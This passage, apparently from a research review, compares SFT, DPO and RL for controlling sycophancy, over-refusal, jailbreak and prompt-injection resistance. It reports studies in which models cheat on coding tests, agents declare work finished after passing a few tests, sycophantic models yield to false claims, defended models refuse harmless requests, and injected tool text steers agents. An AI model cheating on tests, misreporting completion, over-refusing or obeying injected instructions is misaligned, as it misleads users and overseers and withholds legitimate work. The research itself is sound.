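One test measured how often a model adopted misinformation after an adversary argued for it. Another, balanced test gave the model an argument for a wrong answer when it had a right one in half the conversations, and an argument for a right answer when it had a wrong one in the other half.

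| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Balanced test overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training had the best result on the misinformation test, but it nearly eliminated useful corrections on the balanced test. It also left the model slightly worse at keeping right answers, apparently because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Resist-only models averaged 43.9% on plain trivia questions, down from 73.1% before training. A model that gives no answer can't adopt a false one, so the 15.1% may overstate how well these models resist.

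Balanced training made the 70B model better at both resisting pressure and accepting good corrections. In Mistral-7B, it raised the share of correct answers kept under pressure from 25% to 53%, but acceptance of correct corrections fell from 66% to 59%. All three versions of each model were trained with the same losses in the same order, so the differences between them come from the data. The experiment doesn't show whether SFT or DPO contributed more.

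Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether a balanced 8-billion-parameter model switched answers. A simple classifier could predict this with 96% accuracy from only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. That works for trivia, where a model often recognizes a right answer it failed to produce, but it would presumably work badly when a correction is surprising, even if it is well documented.

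### Corrections the model cannot check

If balanced training teaches a model to use plausibility, it should help less on questions where the model has no idea which answer is plausible. A comparison in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) fits that expectation. In the paper's test, DuET-PD, a model answers multiple-choice questions and then faces three rounds of arguments against each answer. The arguments are misleading if the model was right and corrective if it was wrong. Somewhat more than half of the questions cover professional knowledge, and the rest cover safety.

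Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on two datasets. The resist-only set rewarded refuting misleading arguments, and the two-sided set added pairs that rewarded agreeing with valid arguments.

| Training | Knowledge: accepted corrections | Knowledge: accepted false claims | Safety: accepted corrections | Safety: accepted false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
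| Resist-only DPO | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Two-sided DPO | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Before training, the model accepted almost anything it was told about professional knowledge. Resist-only DPO made it reject almost everything, on both safety and knowledge questions. Two-sided DPO taught it to distinguish corrections from false claims on safety questions, where it accepted corrections 56 percentage points more often. On knowledge questions, the gap was only 16 points.

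A likely reason is that the messages contain few clues about whether they are true. Both true and false messages name an option as the correct answer, usually followed by an appeal to evidence, authority or emotion. On a safety question, the model can compare the options to determine which is safer. But it initially answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly, so on those it often has no way to tell a good correction from a bad one. The same problem arose with abstention, where labels helped only if they matched the model's knowledge.

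The safety result also rests on few questions. After two-sided training, the model answered 89% of them correctly before any persuasion, so it could be corrected on only about 50. Tan and colleagues also used a system prompt to instruct the model to be cautious, but this barely changed the results on knowledge.

### Separating pressure from evidence

Ma and colleagues put the cue in the user's message, which varies across three conditions. In the pressure condition, the user says "I think the answer is…" followed by a wrong answer, then asks whether the model is sure. In the evidence condition, the message is a reference note with relevant text. The third condition presents the same text as the user's own opinion.

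The tests covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of common misconceptions, obscure people and places, fact-checking, and math word problems. Before training, three of the models abandoned an average of 50% to 74% of their right answers under pressure, while Qwen3-8B abandoned 17%. Reference notes led the models to correct 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. Presenting the note as the user's opinion lowered that by 7 to 15 percentage points, so the note's apparent source had some effect on the models' answers.

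The researchers then built three kinds of DPO data from each model's own responses. The anti-pressure pairs reward keeping a right answer when the user pushes. The updating pairs reward switching to the right answer when the user provides evidence. The joint set combines the two.

Ma and colleagues found the largest side effect in Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking. Anti-pressure DPO cut unsupported yielding by 32.9 points but also cut updating, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 when it came as the user's opinion. Training on the joint data still cut yielding by 26.4 points and slightly raised updating. Training on the updating pairs alone raised the same model's updating from reference notes on math problems by 15.0 points, but it also raised yielding by 11.7.

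They repeated the training using SFT on the preferred responses. The table shows the changes for three of the models in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets. Updating is measured on reference notes. A good result is a negative number for yielding and a positive one for updating.

| Model and data | Yielding, DPO | Updating, DPO | Yielding, SFT | Updating, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
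| Llama-3.1-8B, anti-pressure | −31.8 | −15.6 | −17.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, joint | −20.8 | +8.4 | −13.7 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, anti-pressure | −17.0 | −2.4 | −17.3 | −3.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, joint | −12.1 | +2.1 | −14.1 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, anti-pressure | +11.1 | +1.7 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, joint | +8.0 | +2.0 | −0.9 | +3.5 |

In Llama and Gemma, adding the updating pairs turned a drop in updating into an increase under both DPO and SFT. The fairest comparison of DPO and SFT is in Gemma, where anti-pressure training with either one reduced yielding by almost the same amount. Updating also fell by similar amounts. In Llama, DPO reduced updating more than SFT did, but it also reduced yielding much more, so the two runs are not matched on yielding.

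DPO made Qwen yield to pressure more often, even when every preference pair favored standing firm. Qwen rarely yielded before training, so DPO had little room to improve it, but that doesn't explain why yielding increased. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause, though nobody has tested it here.

Joint training did not always work. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset under DPO, and 6 of 16 under SFT, one measure improved while another got worse. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure on math problems 11.1 points more often after joint DPO. These counts include some tiny changes, such as a half-point fall in Gemma's updating, so they probably exaggerate the number of real failures. The training data may also have been poorly balanced. Llama's joint set had 875 updating pairs and only 336 anti-pressure pairs, and the researchers did not try other proportions.

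### Do yielding and updating share machinery?

One explanation for the trade-off is that both behaviors depend on the same parts of the model. Ma and colleagues scored individual neurons and attention heads (components that move information between tokens) by how much their response to the user's message shifted the model between the right and wrong answers. They ranked them separately for pressure and for evidence. On the misconceptions dataset, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same in both rankings, depending on the model, while two random lists would almost never share even one.

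They also copied the activity of the top 5,000 components from a conversation with feedback into one without. This reproduced 63% to 85% of the feedback's effect, so the components help produce it. But some of the overlap is to be expected, because both rankings compare a conversation that has a second message with one that does not, and so both would pick out components that respond to any second message. A third ranking, based on an irrelevant message, would show how much of the overlap is specific to changing an answer.

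The average changes that pressure and evidence cause inside the model also point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84 (1 would mean identical directions). Similarity figures like these can be misleading. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a similarity of 0.785 between related directions, then withdrew the result because randomly shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

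Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, have stronger evidence because they removed part of the model. In two open models, they found 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should make sycophantic responses less likely while barely affecting ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and wordings, and the models' general abilities stayed about the same. But the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from experts, reference works and tools, although the researchers hadn't used any such examples to choose the weights.

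When the researchers chose the weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviors therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, but far from all of them.

If yielding and updating overlap only in part, an intervention might be able to target the part they don't share. Ma and colleagues tried this with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it answers. They counted a setting as selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved in both evidence conditions. Only 5 of 36 settings qualified. After they removed from each vector the part that pointed along the other, 10 qualified. Some of those successes may be due to chance, because the test had 120 questions and a single changed answer in Llama-3.1 moved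 the yielding rate by about two points.

### Resisting users, resisting textbooks

The same connection appears in much stronger models. Shapira and colleagues gave two Claude models and two versions of GPT-5.6 multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a particular option was right, varying only who made the claim. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus looks far less sycophantic. But when the prompt credited the suggestion to a reliable source, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus also adopted it less often than Sonnet did (27% versus 98%).

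Opus may simply hold its answers more firmly, whoever disagrees. Similarly, within each model, system prompts that warned only about deferring to the user lowered deference to both the user and reliable sources. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 for the four frontier models.

Whether 27% is too low depends on what a model ought to do. In half the questions, the model started with the right answer and the source contradicted it, so a model that always knew the truth would adopt 50% of the suggestions. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model's updates should be judged by the support available at the time, because the model can't look up the correct answer. On that view, a model should often accept a textbook's claim even if the claim turns out to be false. Opus rejected many useful corrections by either standard, and Sonnet accepted nearly every false claim by the first standard.

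They also found little sign that the models were trying to please the user. A user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount even when the prompt said that only an independent grader would see the response. Penalizing flattery therefore looks like the wrong remedy for factual sycophancy, at least in these models.

### Which stage of training teaches yielding?

Researchers can't trace where the behavior came from in the four frontier models because the developers don't release versions from intermediate training stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 open models from five families, from pre-training through SFT and DPO to release.

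A simple count of changed answers combines two quantities, the lead and the push. The lead is how much more probable the model's own answer is than the suggested one, measured in log-odds. The push is how much a suggestion reduces that lead. An answer flips to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a push of 3 can overturn a lead of 2 but not a lead of 4.

When the claim appeared in the original question, pre-trained models already responded more to some sources than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. After later training, the same source still had more influence in 196 of 200 comparisons, but the lead of the model's own answer was 2 to 20 times larger. Released models therefore changed fewer answers, even though they gave the claims no less weight. The larger lead makes a model as resistant to correction when its answer is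 wrong as it is to pressure when its answer is right.

Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. When a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the three pre-trained models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training abandoned more of its answers, and this increase was already present after SFT. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often after SFT, and DPO reduced this. In OLMo 2, another open family from the Allen Institute for AI, models gave in more often after SFT and more often again after DPO. Since DPO had opposite effects in the two families, the cause is more likely to be the data than the objective.

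When the user named an alternative answer, every post-SFT version of OLMo 2 abandoned all of its firmest answers. The model's certainty made no difference, so this is close to yielding every time. Further training does not have to produce this result, since Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up nearly all of its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones.

### Room to think before answering again

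These measurements take the model's answer from a single token, which leaves it no room to reconsider. Lee tested whether giving it room changes the results. After each answer, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could write a reply before giving its final choice. With a limit of 96 tokens for the reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers on a general knowledge test and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%.

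The net effect depends on how many answers were right at the start. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) · c − a · k

Objections therefore raise accuracy when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, and objections raised it by 5.7 points. With short replies, the threshold was 59%, and accuracy fell slightly. At the same rates of correction and yielding, objections would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 90%, because it has more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct.

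Reply length also affected whether the two behaviors shared an internal signal. A probe trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, but only when replies were short. With long replies, adding the probe to the model's own confidence did not improve the prediction.

In Lee's experiments, the user supplied no evidence and the model had to find its own mistake, so its corrections are not rational updating. The experiments also used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Still, part of the trade-off in other studies could come from cutting off the model's reasoning, since the same trade-off appeared when Qwen3-4B had to answer immediately. In that condition, a steering vector that reduced abandoned answers from 6.1% to zero also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%.

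### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

Another approach is to train a model to behave as if the user's opinion were absent. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped version in which the user also says which answer they prefer. The model answers the clean prompt, and SFT trains it to give that same response to the wrapped one:

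loss = −log π(y_clean | x_wrapped)

Here y_clean is the model's own response to the clean prompt. A second version works on the model's internal activity h instead of its output. It minimizes the average of

‖h(x_wrapped) − h₀(x_clean)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. The activity h₀ comes from the model before training.

The researchers compared both versions with DPO, which trained the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the wrapped one, and with SFT on stale data, meaning responses from an older model. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models. Both kinds of consistency training reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. SFT on stale data did worse than output consistency in every model, apart from a tie on sycophancy in the smallest. DPO was very effective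 in the smallest model but was the least effective method in Gemini. The stale responses came from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, and output consistency also uses the SFT loss, so the worse results from stale data are better evidence about the quality of the targets than about the loss.

They then applied the methods to jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get past a model's refusal training. On one set of attacks, output consistency cut the success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output consistency and 38.1% after activation consistency. But output consistency also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. It answered 75.5% of them, compared with 88.3% after activation consistency. DPO often stopped at least as many attacks as output consistency, but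 it led to more refusals of harmless requests.

That drawback is unsurprising, because every target in the jailbreak data was a refusal, even though each example came from a pair of prompts, one clean and one disguised. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the disguised one, and they deliberately added no harmless requests.

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two similar prompts, so it is in one sense the opposite of context contrast. This is right only if the difference between the prompts should never affect the response. A role-play frame around a request for bomb instructions meets that condition, and a user's unexplained preference for option B roughly does too. But a reference note, or a user's report of having just looked something up, should sometimes affect the response.

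The sycophancy experiments can't show whether models learned to resist pressure while still accepting good corrections, because the user always preferred a wrong answer in both training and testing. A model that ignored everything users say about the answer would have scored perfectly. The researchers warn that their models might have learned to ignore too much.

### Whose instructions count?

Deference also becomes a problem when a model reads webpages, emails or the output of tools. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in this material, for example telling an email assistant to forward private files. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be safe from this attack but often useless, because documents also contain legitimate instructions, such as a website's instruction to confirm a password change with the code it just emailed.

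Two well-known defenses, StruQ (which uses SFT) and SecAlign (which uses DPO), train a model to ignore injected instructions. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested which cue these defenses rely on by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counting how often each model refused to answer each question.

| Defense | Llama 3, first question | Llama 3, second question | Mistral, first question | Mistral, second question |
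|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| StruQ (SFT) | 6.0% | 90.0% | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| SecAlign (DPO) | 3.5% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Both defenses had trained the models to treat later text in the prompt as suspect, because attacks often appear there in the training data. The side effect was worse with SFT in Llama and with DPO in Mistral, so neither objective protects against this reliance on position. Li and colleagues also found that adding one word common in attacks, such as "override", could raise refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while similar technical terms did not.

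The natural remedy is to remove the link from the training data. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that the original SecAlign made larger models substantially less useful, especially as agents. Meta-SecAlign places injections at random positions in the training prompts and uses the model's own responses as targets. Both changes helped, although the training method is still DPO.

Randomizing the position doesn't teach a model which instructions in a document are legitimate. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that defended models would carry out a task until a tool's output told them what to do next, then stop. In one case, the user asked the model to change a password without further help. The original model fetched the verification code and completed the change, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. Models defended with SFT and models defended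 with DPO both made this kind of error.

RAISED is a form of consistency training that tries to teach a model to ignore attacks in tool outputs while still following legitimate guidance. The model first invents tasks, many of which require following legitimate guidance from a tool, and solves them. It then writes attacks to insert into the tool outputs. Training makes the model's next-token probabilities match those of the original model on the clean conversation, whether or not the attack is present. The legitimate guidance stays in both versions, so the model has to ignore the attack without ignoring the rest of the tool output.

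Dhouib and colleagues compared this objective with SFT and DPO on the same 5,000 examples for the same number of steps. They then measured how far each model's probabilities had drifted from the original model's, using the average KL divergence on 500 ordinary questions. SFT caused about 44 times as much drift as the new objective, and DPO about 29 times as much. The new objective explicitly penalizes drift on clean conversations, which SFT and DPO do not, and the lower drift carried over to questions unlike those in training.

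The practical difference shows in AgentDyn, a benchmark whose documents may contain both attacks and instructions the model needs to follow. The table gives results for Gemma-4-12B, and SecAlign++ is the defense from *Meta-SecAlign*.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 61.7% | 55.5% |
| SecAlign++ (DPO) | 1.0% | 45.6% | 46.2% |
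| RAISED | 1.6% | 60.0% | 55.5% |

SecAlign++ stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model completed about a quarter fewer tasks than before. On five other tests of tool use, without attacks, the same model did about as well as before or better. This suggests that the model became reluctant to follow instructions in documents rather than less skilled in general. The drop was much smaller in a second model, Nemotron, whose completion rate fell from 25.0% to 22.2%.

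These two defenses differ in both data and loss. In experiments that varied one at a time, the new loss preserved more useful behavior than SFT or DPO on the same data, and the self-written tasks helped further. The attacks in these benchmarks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could study the defended model might do better. None of the comparisons includes a defense trained with RL, which could reward a model for finishing the user's task and penalize it for carrying out the attacker's.

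## Does reinforcement learning keep a behavior tied to its cue?

RL has features that should help a model learn when to use a behavior. A grader can score the same response differently in different contexts, and the model trains on its own responses, so the mistakes it makes during training get low scores. Training on its own responses may also change the model less than imitating someone else's text does, and of these advantages, this one has the strongest experimental support. But RL reinforces whatever earns reward, and the resulting behavior can spread to contexts the reward never covered.

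### Following a rule that changes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models apply the rule stated in the prompt or the one they practiced. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 under the rule in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 under the rule in the test prompts. A navigation task used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The stated rule is the cue, so a model that ignores it will do badly on the test, however well it learned the training rule.

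The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows the share of card games the model solved, or of navigation steps it took correctly, under the new rule.

| Task | After initial SFT | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
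| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Every result improved with RL and worsened with more SFT. A model that kept giving compass directions when the prompt asked for relative ones would score close to the 1.3% in the third row.

The training data for each task were one-sided in that they contained only one rule. The toy model predicts that both SFT and RL would turn that rule into a habit, but RL did not. The comparison gave SFT and RL equal compute but did not match how well each model had learned the training rule. RL's gains in the card game also depended on feedback from a program that checked each equation, after which the model could revise it. RL raised success under the new rule by 6.0 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by 0.5 points with one round.

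RL also failed from some starting points. When Chu and colleagues ran RL on a model overtrained with SFT, the model kept applying the old rule, and its performance under the new one did not recover. Without any SFT, the model rambled so much that the program could find no answers to reward.

### Why RL may change a model less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much a model forgets while it learns something new. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions or tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and RL. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. RL left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, with the largest drop after math training.

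Xue and colleagues found that SFT on refusals made the model refuse math problems too, while RL did not. Their KL penalty may not fully explain the difference, because RL can leave abilities far from the training task intact without one.

Their explanation starts from the fact that most tasks have many right responses. Suppose a model can give two right responses, A and B, or a wrong one, C. The last column below shows how far each model has moved from the original.

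| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Closest model that is always right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| SFT with B as the only target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the closest solution. In this example, that solution removes C and keeps A and B in their original proportions. SFT moves the model toward the responses in its data, which may be ones the model rarely gave. The toy model could not show this difference because only one of its two responses is right, so SFT and RL end at the same solution.

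They tested the explanation with a small image classifier that was allowed to label a picture of an even digit with any even digit. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58% in the classifier. They calculated the divergence for these figures in the opposite direction from the proof, but in the classifier either direction predicted forgetting well.

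To test whether the loss matters, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its starting point and used them for SFT. This caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the responses it trained on, which SFT can use too.

One experiment on the chemistry questions separated the effect of on-policy data from the effect of learning from bad responses. RL that used only the model's correct samples performed much like ordinary RL. SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, contrasted correct responses with wrong ones from another model, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Learning from bad responses therefore did not by itself keep the model close to where it started.

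A model that forgets little can still leak the trained behavior. It can keep its science scores and yet refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When trained with generic harmless data, Xue and colleagues' SFT and RL models both refused nearly all the hard OR-Bench prompts. Staying close to the starting model seems to preserve behavior better on prompts far from the training data than on prompts that only resemble the cue.

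### DPO and PPO on the same data

An older comparison found RL better than DPO on some measures and worse on others. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of Tülu 2 13B, a predecessor of Tülu 3, on each of five preference datasets, one with DPO and the other with PPO against a reward model trained on the same preferences. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across a broad set of tests. It scored 2.3 points higher on safety but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

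Nearly all of PPO's safety advantage over DPO came from one dataset, made from votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The model scored 91.8 on safety before preference training, 67.3 after DPO on these votes and 79.4 after PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods differed by less than one point. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the voters tended to prefer more toxic responses. If so, PPO moved the model toward that preference less than DPO did.

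The result from Shenfeld and colleagues may explain the difference, since PPO trains on the model's own samples and DPO here used fixed responses. But PPO also had an explicit KL penalty and a separate reward model, and either could have softened the effect. The data mattered more than the method. Across 14 datasets, all with DPO, the overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

### Is SFT bound to generalize badly?

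Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that problems some earlier researchers attributed to SFT came from how they used it. They trained models on about 20,000 math problems with long worked reasoning, then tested them on other subjects. After eight passes through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was better than the original model at math, coding, science and following instructions. After only one pass, it had improved greatly at math but little at coding or science, and had become worse at following instructions, which matched the usual account of SFT.

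Performance outside math often fell before it recovered, so results from short training were misleading. The number of passes through the data mattered more than the number of examples. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a graduate-level science test, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%.

The content of the examples mattered too. The first three datasets in the table use the same math questions, and the last uses a simple number puzzle.

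| SFT data for Qwen3-14B-Base | Math | Coding | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Number puzzles with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

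The loss was the same in every row, but a researcher who used only the human-written solutions would conclude that SFT damages everything. The starting model also mattered. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little or got worse on every test, even with the best data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, filtering the SFT examples to try to close the gap between SFT and RL in models that handle images.

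Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. With the same starting model, questions and number of updates, SFT did better on all five tests of reasoning. They don't conclude that SFT is generally better, because the two methods used different total amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

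These results rule out the broad claim that SFT can only memorize. They do not fully answer Chu and colleagues, because better coding after math training does not show that a model will switch rules when instructed to in the prompt. They also do not contradict *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether an assistant kept its old skills. Ren and colleagues instead studied how new skills transfer when training starts from a pre-trained model.

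### RL follows whatever earns the reward

The argument against relying on RL is that the model learns what the grader rewards, which may differ from what developers meant. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained models to follow a written set of principles, then used RL that rewarded breaking them. The earlier training slowed the models' shift toward breaking the principles in one setting, but did not prevent it.

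Another experiment used coding tasks with tests that a model could pass by cheating. The original model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, cheated on 3% of one set of new tasks before this training and 38% afterwards. The models trained on the principles also learned to cheat. Adding conversations in which models were rewarded for following the principles, including the one against gaming tests, did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks. A model could learn both the rule and the cheating because they were rewarded in different contexts.

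Khursheed and colleagues also tracked leakage during an RL run on gpt-oss-20b, without the training on principles. The run rewarded an unwanted behavior when the prompt contained a marker and penalized it otherwise. Midway through, the behavior also appeared on up to a third of requests without the marker. By the end, it appeared on 96% of requests with the marker and under 1% of those without it.

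A two-sided reward eventually removed most of the leakage but did not prevent it earlier in training. Leakage rises and falls similarly in the toy model. One run can't show how large the peak usually is, but it does show that testing only the final model could miss a problem in an earlier version. The finished model also responded to some similar markers, so it had learned a broader cue than the exact one used in training.

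Flawed rewards can also teach an agent to stop too early. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do computer work by typing commands. In one experiment, the reward gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. The agent's scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on outside benchmarks, apparently because it had learned to pass a few tests and declare the work finished. An agent that started from SFT on a wider range of skills avoided this drop, even with the same reward.

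Yao and colleagues then checked a public collection of training tasks, flagged more than 60% for problems such as weak tests, and kept fewer than 30%. On one outside benchmark, the gains from RL on the smaller set were 30% larger on average than those from RL on the full collection, and on another they were 106% larger.

### When should a behavior spread?

In the same study, training agents with RL on some kinds of tasks also changed how they behaved on other kinds. Yao and colleagues divided their tasks into eight domains and trained one agent with RL on only two of them, debugging and systems work. The table gives the share of new tasks solved.

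| Training | Debugging | Systems | Data | Numerical | Security | All eight domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.5% | 26.2% | 29.2% | 45.5% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| SFT, then RL on two domains | 52.2% | 46.4% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| SFT, then RL on all eight | 54.3% | 52.4% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 40.6% | 53.9% |

Training on two domains gave most of the benefit of training on eight. The figures for single domains are imprecise because the whole test had only about 300 tasks. But the agent's habits, such as how often it repeated itself, also changed in the untrained domains.

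Developers would welcome it if an agent trained to avoid pointless repetition in two domains also avoided it in other kinds of work. The intended cue is much broader than the two training domains, so an agent that improved only in those domains would be relying on a proxy cue. Whether spread counts as leakage depends on where developers want the behavior, which can't be determined from the training prompts alone.

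Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long math reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the data were all math problems. The models talked themselves into answering in 67% of responses after training on long reasoning, 31% after training on the same solutions without it, and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and treated their own refusals as obstacles too. Developers want persistence when a program fails to run, but not when the model has a good reason to stop. A model can't learn that difference from math problems alone, whether it is trained with SFT or RL.

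### Selecting among learned policies

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (2026) offers an account of how RL can help in one context and do damage in another. It treats a model as a mixture of policies, each of which is a way of responding that may depend on context:

π(y | x) = Σₖ w(k | x) · πₖ(y | x)

Here πₖ is one policy, and w(k | x) is the probability that the model uses it on prompt x. SFT teaches the model the policies. RL then raises w for the policies that get the most reward in training and may leave the policies themselves unchanged.

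In the paper's experiment, SFT first created such a mixture. The same questions then appeared with one of two formatting tags. RL on questions with either tag drove performance on the same questions with the other tag to zero.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has one policy that solves only questions with the first tag, another that solves only questions with the second, and a third that solves both. It uses them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, so it solves 60% of questions with either tag. RL on the first tag eliminates the second policy, which never earns a reward. But it doesn't favor the third policy over the first, since both always succeed. If those two keep their original proportions, the model now solves every question with the first tag but only 33% of those with the second. Without the third policy, it would solve none of those with the second. Training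 on both tags would favor the third policy, because it earns a reward every time and the others do so only half the time.

This also suggests why RL could not rescue the overtrained model of Chu and colleagues, since there may have been no policy using the new rule left for RL to select. Yao and colleagues similarly describe SFT as supplying skills and RL as changing how the agent combines them. In their agents, skills that tended to appear together before RL mostly still did afterwards (correlation 0.83), but which tasks drew on similar sets of skills changed much more (correlation 0.27). Some of that change could be chance, because an agent may solve the same task differently on two attempts.

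The experiment behind the mixture account shows only what can happen, because its competing policies were created deliberately. The paper warns that this setup may not resemble natural failures. In the study by Yao and colleagues, RL on two domains improved performance on the others, so the policies it favored were evidently useful outside the training tasks.

### What RL adds to a two-sided reward

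Developers who have harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and a grader that scores responses to both correctly could use RL, or they could use SFT on the same prompts with refusals and helpful answers as targets. Either method would teach the model when to refuse and when to help. RL has the added benefit of not prescribing how the model answers, so the model can keep its usual ways of helping and refusing, while SFT also teaches the wording and habits of whoever wrote the targets. This difference probably matters most for prompts unlike anything in training.

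RL may still need some SFT first, so that the model produces good refusals for the reward to reinforce.

A fair test would add a third method, SFT on the model's own correct responses to the same two-sided prompts. Researchers would compare models trained with each method at the point where they refuse harmful requests equally often, and count how often each model refuses look-alikes and unrelated prompts. If the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues carry over to refusal, the third method should produce about as few of those refusals as RL.

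## How far does a narrow lesson spread under different objectives?

Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. Changing the objective has contained this spread most reliably when the new objective includes a term that preserves the model's other behavior. In some experiments, adding a few well-chosen examples also contained the spread, without any change to the loss.

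### Emergent misalignment

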